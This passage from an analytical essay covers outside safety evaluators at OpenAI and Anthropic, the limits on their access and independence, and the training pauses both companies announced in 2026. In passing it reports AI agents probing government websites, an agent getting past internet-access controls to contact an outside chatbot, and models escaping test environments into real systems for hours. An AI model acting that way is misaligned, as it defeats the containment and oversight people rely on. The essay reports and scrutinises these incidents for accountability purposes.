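On September 12, after Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators with access like that of employees, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Critics soon compared the November agreements with that pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees it may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

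Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the assessors have very narrow access. She said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, who help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

Under the rules for Apollo, if an engineer who isn't on the approved list tells an Apollo researcher that a team skipped a test, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation goes any further. If the engineer is on the list, the conversation can continue, but Apollo can't publish the claim unless it establishes the fact independently or gets a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know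 that something was missing, but they might not know that it was a skipped test.

Some of this is defensible, since staff can misremember things or know only part of a story, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every rumour in a published report. But an evaluator can address that concern by checking claims before publishing them, without a list of approved speakers. The list mainly affects which claims the evaluator hears.

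Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all when Altman had already promised continued access like an employee's.

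According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed the employees for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration on safety. The former employees may have a grievance, and without the details nobody outside can judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. But they knew the negotiations firsthand, and their main complaint matches the terms Apollo published. The dismissals may also make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor, even when the rules allow them to speak.

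OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations don't yet have a common standard. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Raila also said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list, and that there was a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things the assessors had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims.

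The lack of a standard explains why two companies might choose different rules, but it doesn't justify calling OpenAI's access "employee-like". Hardly any employee needs permission to talk to a colleague, and OpenAI's own staff use Slack. On the published terms, OpenAI had not kept Altman's pledge by the end of November. It still could, because it describes these agreements as a first phase. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics thezvi quotes, considers them reasonable collaborations if broader ones follow.

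OpenAI can probably claim to be meeting the Accord, which requires only that an independent outsider assess its controls. As thezvi notes, the announcement cites the Accord but not the September pledge, so it is harder to tell whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by that stronger promise.

### Does anyone check whether the company follows its own rules?

Thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors has this task. Their assignments cover models, tests and monitors. For example, Apollo could discover that a model had attempted subversion during internal use, without checking whether the staff who saw the alert followed OpenAI's policy. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example, but the alignment assessment covers only one training run.

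Transluce may come closest to being able to find a broken rule in 2027. With information on how test results influence releases, it could compare a result with the decision that followed. It would also need the version of the rule in force that day, knowledge of what the decision-makers knew, and freedom to publish its findings about unreleased models.

Anthropic's terms are more promising because METR may publish findings on the company's "practices" as well as its models, which allows it to examine compliance. METR already did this in part when it reviewed the August risk report, because it examined whether the models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. But the terms don't require METR to check compliance, and six people with a broad remit could easily spend a year on the models without reading the minutes of a release meeting.

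Those minutes would help most in checking the claim that safety delayed a release, which is the hardest claim to verify. An evaluator with real employee-like access could compare them with old launch plans and see whether a "safety delay" began after engineers had already reported that the model wasn't ready.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*. But it accepts access and tokens (the units companies use to measure and charge for model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and it also uses them for its own research and engineering. At commercial prices, these could be worth a lot of money.

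METR's operations depend more heavily on the companies. It can't study unreleased models or internal data unless a developer gives it access, and both programmes are voluntary. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back, and it can know this without being threatened. The companies also choose their evaluators, so a group with a reputation for harsh reports may never get an offer.

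METR's record suggests that it hasn't become lenient so far. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research chapter of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the chapter did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers criticised the analysis, including a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards, which is to the credit of both. But outsiders see only the evaluations that companies agree to, and wouldn't know if both companies had quietly turned down a harsher evaluator.

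Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Thezvi mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't desperate to please OpenAI. Still, it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it. Anthropic's rule against holding equity wouldn't cover this case, because OpenAI would own shares in the assessor rather than the reverse.

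Even a fully independent evaluator can read only some of a lab's records. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests. If they read 1,000 randomly chosen records from a training run that produced a million and found no misconduct, the rule of three implies that the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 bad cases. A targeted search would find more of them, but only the kinds someone thought to look for.

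Evaluators can use AI for some of the reading. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to do this on a large scale. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Evaluators who use a developer's own models for this would also be trusting the systems they came to examine.

Anthropic compares its programme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt in one respect, because an examiner who is there every day can ask for a document when a question comes up, while a visitor has to guess in advance what will matter. Krell thinks the comparison is otherwise unfavourable to Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners, rotating staff and procedures refined over decades. Rotation protects against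 examiners gradually coming to see a company as its staff do, a risk that METR's six will also face if they stay for years.

The larger difference is legal power. Bank examiners work for a regulator, so a bank can't choose them, dismiss them or decide which of its employees they may question, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish its findings, though this gives it one advantage, since examiners' reports on individual banks are usually confidential. If METR finds that Anthropic ignored one of its own safety rules, Anthropic's customers and competitors can read about it, except for anything Anthropic is entitled to redact.

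## Announced pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

METR can report that Anthropic broke one of its own rules only if Anthropic has a rule that applies. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and dropped its promise to pause. Nine months later, it announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, although it was no longer committed to pausing.

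### What the written rules allow

The first RSP, from September 2023, tied dangerous levels of capability to sets of safeguards that Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model was about to reach one of those capability levels before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop. It wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

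Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which widened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

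Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and contains two lists. The first covers what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do, including keeping its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, such as security good enough to stop hostile states from stealing model weights. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards like these only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic publishes non-binding safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

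Anthropic (2026) said it made the change mainly because acting alone was difficult. The highest levels of security probably require government help, and the US government had shown little interest in safety rules. The thresholds had also proved vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory study didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

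The RSP adds that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. This argument is reasonable but hard to test. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic now commits to safety only when it is ahead. Outsiders can't easily tell when it is ahead, because that depends partly on unreleased models.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they expect Anthropic to face less outcry for reporting an unacceptable risk and justifying a release anyway than for breaking a promise to pause.

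In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can pause whenever it sees fit, even if the RSP doesn't require it. So a pause at Anthropic isn't by itself evidence that a rule constrained the company.

OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement more easily than the other conditions, but they couldn't see an adjustment that OpenAI kept secret.

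### What each company stopped

The announcements differ a good deal in scope.

| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | What continued | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment; the largest planned run | Astra work that met stricter controls | After two weeks; August 28 for the largest run |
| OpenAI, by September 25 | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | No date given, only a condition |
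| Anthropic, August 31 | Outside cyber evaluations; reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Training in other environments | Training after several weeks |
| Anthropic, October 26 and November 30 | The start of pretraining for the next model | Smaller-scale research | Planned for January |
| Anthropic, November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | When Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

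OpenAI's August pause came after the attack on Hugging Face and the discovery that GPT-6 Astra might be a Critical model. OpenAI restarted its largest run six days before it released Astra.

The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run had got past controls on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause to other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to OpenAI. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, so its most capable models were using tools again within eight weeks. The launch doesn't show when training resumed, because OpenAI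 may have trained that model earlier. (The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public three days after the pause, concerned a release.)

Anthropic's summer pause also followed accidents. Four of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. An error during tests with a partner had left the environment connected to the internet.

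Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing on October 26, as covered by NDTV. In it, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, when a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that pretraining of the next model had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by then. The Associated Press reported that no incident had forced the decision. This is probably the delay mentioned in the prospectus. If so, NDTV's headline is misleading, because on October 26 there was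 no training run to halt.

A delay from November to January could last from 32 to 91 days, and "at least six weeks" rules out only delays shorter than 42 days. If the delay is exactly six weeks, pretraining was due no earlier than November 20. At most ten days of the delay had then passed when Amodei announced it, and the rest was still planned.

Anthropic is using the pause partly to move staff to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved indefinitely from building and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were in the process of joining them. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News' *A six-week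 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Safety and security research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. It may slow research very little, because researchers can keep using the previous model, and a company that tests a new model for two weeks before giving it to its researchers would lose no time.

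### When a delay says something about priorities

Economists call an action costly signalling when it reveals something about a person or company because others would not find it worth copying. If a less careful company would also have delayed a release, the delay does not show that a company cares about safety.

Let c be the commercial cost of a delay, g the outside benefits, such as goodwill or a higher share price, and s the value the company places on the extra safety. The company delays if

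s + g > c.

Suppose a delay costs a company 10 and brings it 4 in goodwill. A company that values the extra safety at 8 will delay, because the total benefit is 12, but a company that places no value on safety won't. If the goodwill is worth 11, both will delay, and customers can't tell from the delay which company values safety.

A six-week delay looks like a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. METR also found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a six-week delay probably means more lost progress than it would have a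 year earlier.

Several things reduce what Anthropic loses from the delay. It launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so it had new products to sell. In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledged that continuing small-scale research would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it. Researchers can use the extra weeks to improve the design of the run. Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power whether it uses it or not, but it can use idle machines to serve customers.

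The size of g is harder to estimate. Anthropic had listed its shares 11 days before the essay, in the largest offering on record. On the day of the essay, the shares rose about 7% at the opening, according to Nolan, and closed up 15.9%. A CNN article published by Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the gain was roughly $200 billion. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, or less than $8 billion for six weeks. If even a twentieth of the gain, about $10 billion, came from the essay, it would exceed Anthropic's revenue for the six weeks it gave up.

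But the share price is poor evidence of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, points out that MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close. Funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. Unconfirmed rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Since October 26, investors had been able to read about a delay of more than a month, so the price at the listing should already have reflected most of its cost.

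Other benefits don't depend on the stock market. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the listing, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared a few days before that it was not a safe lab, so the company had good reason to want better news. Amodei also writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. This may encourage rivals to copy the practice, as he hopes, but looking responsible also helps Anthropic hire.

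How strongly the delay indicates a commitment to safety also depends on its cause. Even a company with no interest in public safety would want to protect its weights from theft, because they are among its most valuable property. If the new isolated cluster wasn't ready in November, any developer that wanted to use it would have had to wait. Time spent on alignment is stronger evidence of a commitment to safety, but a company that sells agents also has a commercial reason to make them behave. Amodei hasn't said how much of the delay was due to security and how much to alignment.

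### Reasons to believe Anthropic, and reasons to doubt it

Anthropic used the risk factors section of its prospectus to disclose a delay, before it had sold any shares to the public. In the same section, it warned that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. Unlike in the summer, the company wasn't responding to an incident, and its own rules didn't require it to wait.

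The delay also goes against Anthropic's business plan. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's strategy depends on using AI to build better AI, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it would not slow frontier development alone. The November measures go slightly further than that position. They also follow a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

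The main reason to doubt the delay is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date before it passed. Anthropic also decides when it is satisfied and when training begins, so it controls when the delay starts and ends. Tech Trenches adds that the company's warnings this year have tended to come close to a product launch or a fundraising round, while the products that bring in money arrived on time. This proves little about motive, because Anthropic releases models and raises money so often that almost any warning would come close to one or the other.

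Anthropic therefore probably delayed the run, but it is much less certain that a company indifferent to safety would have kept to the original date. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of its priorities because they followed incidents that had embarrassed the company and drawn regulators' attention. A careless company might also have paused, if only to stop its agents from breaking into other networks. The pauses are still evidence that OpenAI was willing to interrupt its training.

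### Records that would confirm the delay

An investigator would need to compare several records, because each one leaves something out.

| Record | What it could show | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training schedule from before the decision | Whether pretraining was due in November | Staff, the board, probably METR's embedded team |
| Computing logs | When the run began and what the machines did before that | Staff, probably METR's team; cloud suppliers in part |
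| Reports on the data, software and cluster | Whether the run could have started on time | Engineers, managers, probably METR's team |
| Staffing records | How many people moved, and whether they later moved back | Managers and the employees themselves |
| The written decision | Who decided, and for what reasons | Senior leaders, the board |

The readiness reports are especially useful because they could rule out a technical cause. Courts and state investigators could demand any of these records, but that takes time.

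METR's six staff at Anthropic are best placed to check sooner. Anthropic might require them to redact the dates, but they could probably still say whether the run had been ready to start. METR's task at OpenAI is narrower, covering one large training run, and may not include the records relevant to the September pause.

Anthropic could also make its next delay easier to verify by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its training schedule, a short code computed from the document that doesn't reveal its contents. If it later released the schedule, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the dates hadn't changed. The company could still have put an unrealistic date in the original schedule.

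To check the 14-day rule, someone would have to examine which research jobs used the new model during those two weeks and decide whether each one counted as safety work. This takes judgement, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more capable. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping or publishing a log.

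### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In his first essay, in September, he had asked for evaluators inside companies, coordination among developers in democracies, and then coordination with other governments, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes. The second essay sets out five principles for a federal law covering frontier developers:

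1. Developers assess the risks before each major training run, before internal use and before release, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and dangers to national security. A regulator can block a model that is too dangerous.
3. Every developer admits embedded evaluators with access like that of employees.
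4. A speed limit prevents models from building their successors without human involvement.
5. Developers may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards have kept up. An agency sets the thresholds.

The speed limit would start as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. The agency could extend it. Even the initial wait is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. The longer wait is defensible if the danger is a race, because a company that waits three months alone may fall behind. But because the waits differ so much, Anthropic's experiment won't measure the burden of the proposed law.

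Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that mandatory reports and tests would have "teeth". All the major developers already test their models, and a company could satisfy a reporting rule without revealing much. Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The regulator's power to block a model partly answers this objection, but only if the regulator understands the test results well enough to use it.

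Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports that he calls it the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it off. Le Pogam also thinks the large companies would end up writing the rules and keeping competitors out. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and evaluators more easily than one trying to catch up. Limiting the law to frontier developers spares most small companies, but not those that might soon challenge Anthropic. The economist Alex Tabarrok is less suspicious because, he argues, companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public, UA.News reports.

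Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics better evidence. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic promised to revise the part about the states, and Amodei's essay now takes nearly the opposite position.

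OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as the essay. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want flexible limits on how far an AI's intelligence may exceed that of people, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each increase. They propose to measure progress by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers calculate this measure differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Unlike Amodei, Altman and Brockman don't explain what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

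Amodei's proposed speed limit had no bill text or sponsor when he published the essay. The president also opposes it, and had already rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In response to the worry about China, Amodei argues that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that tighter chip export controls would help preserve it.
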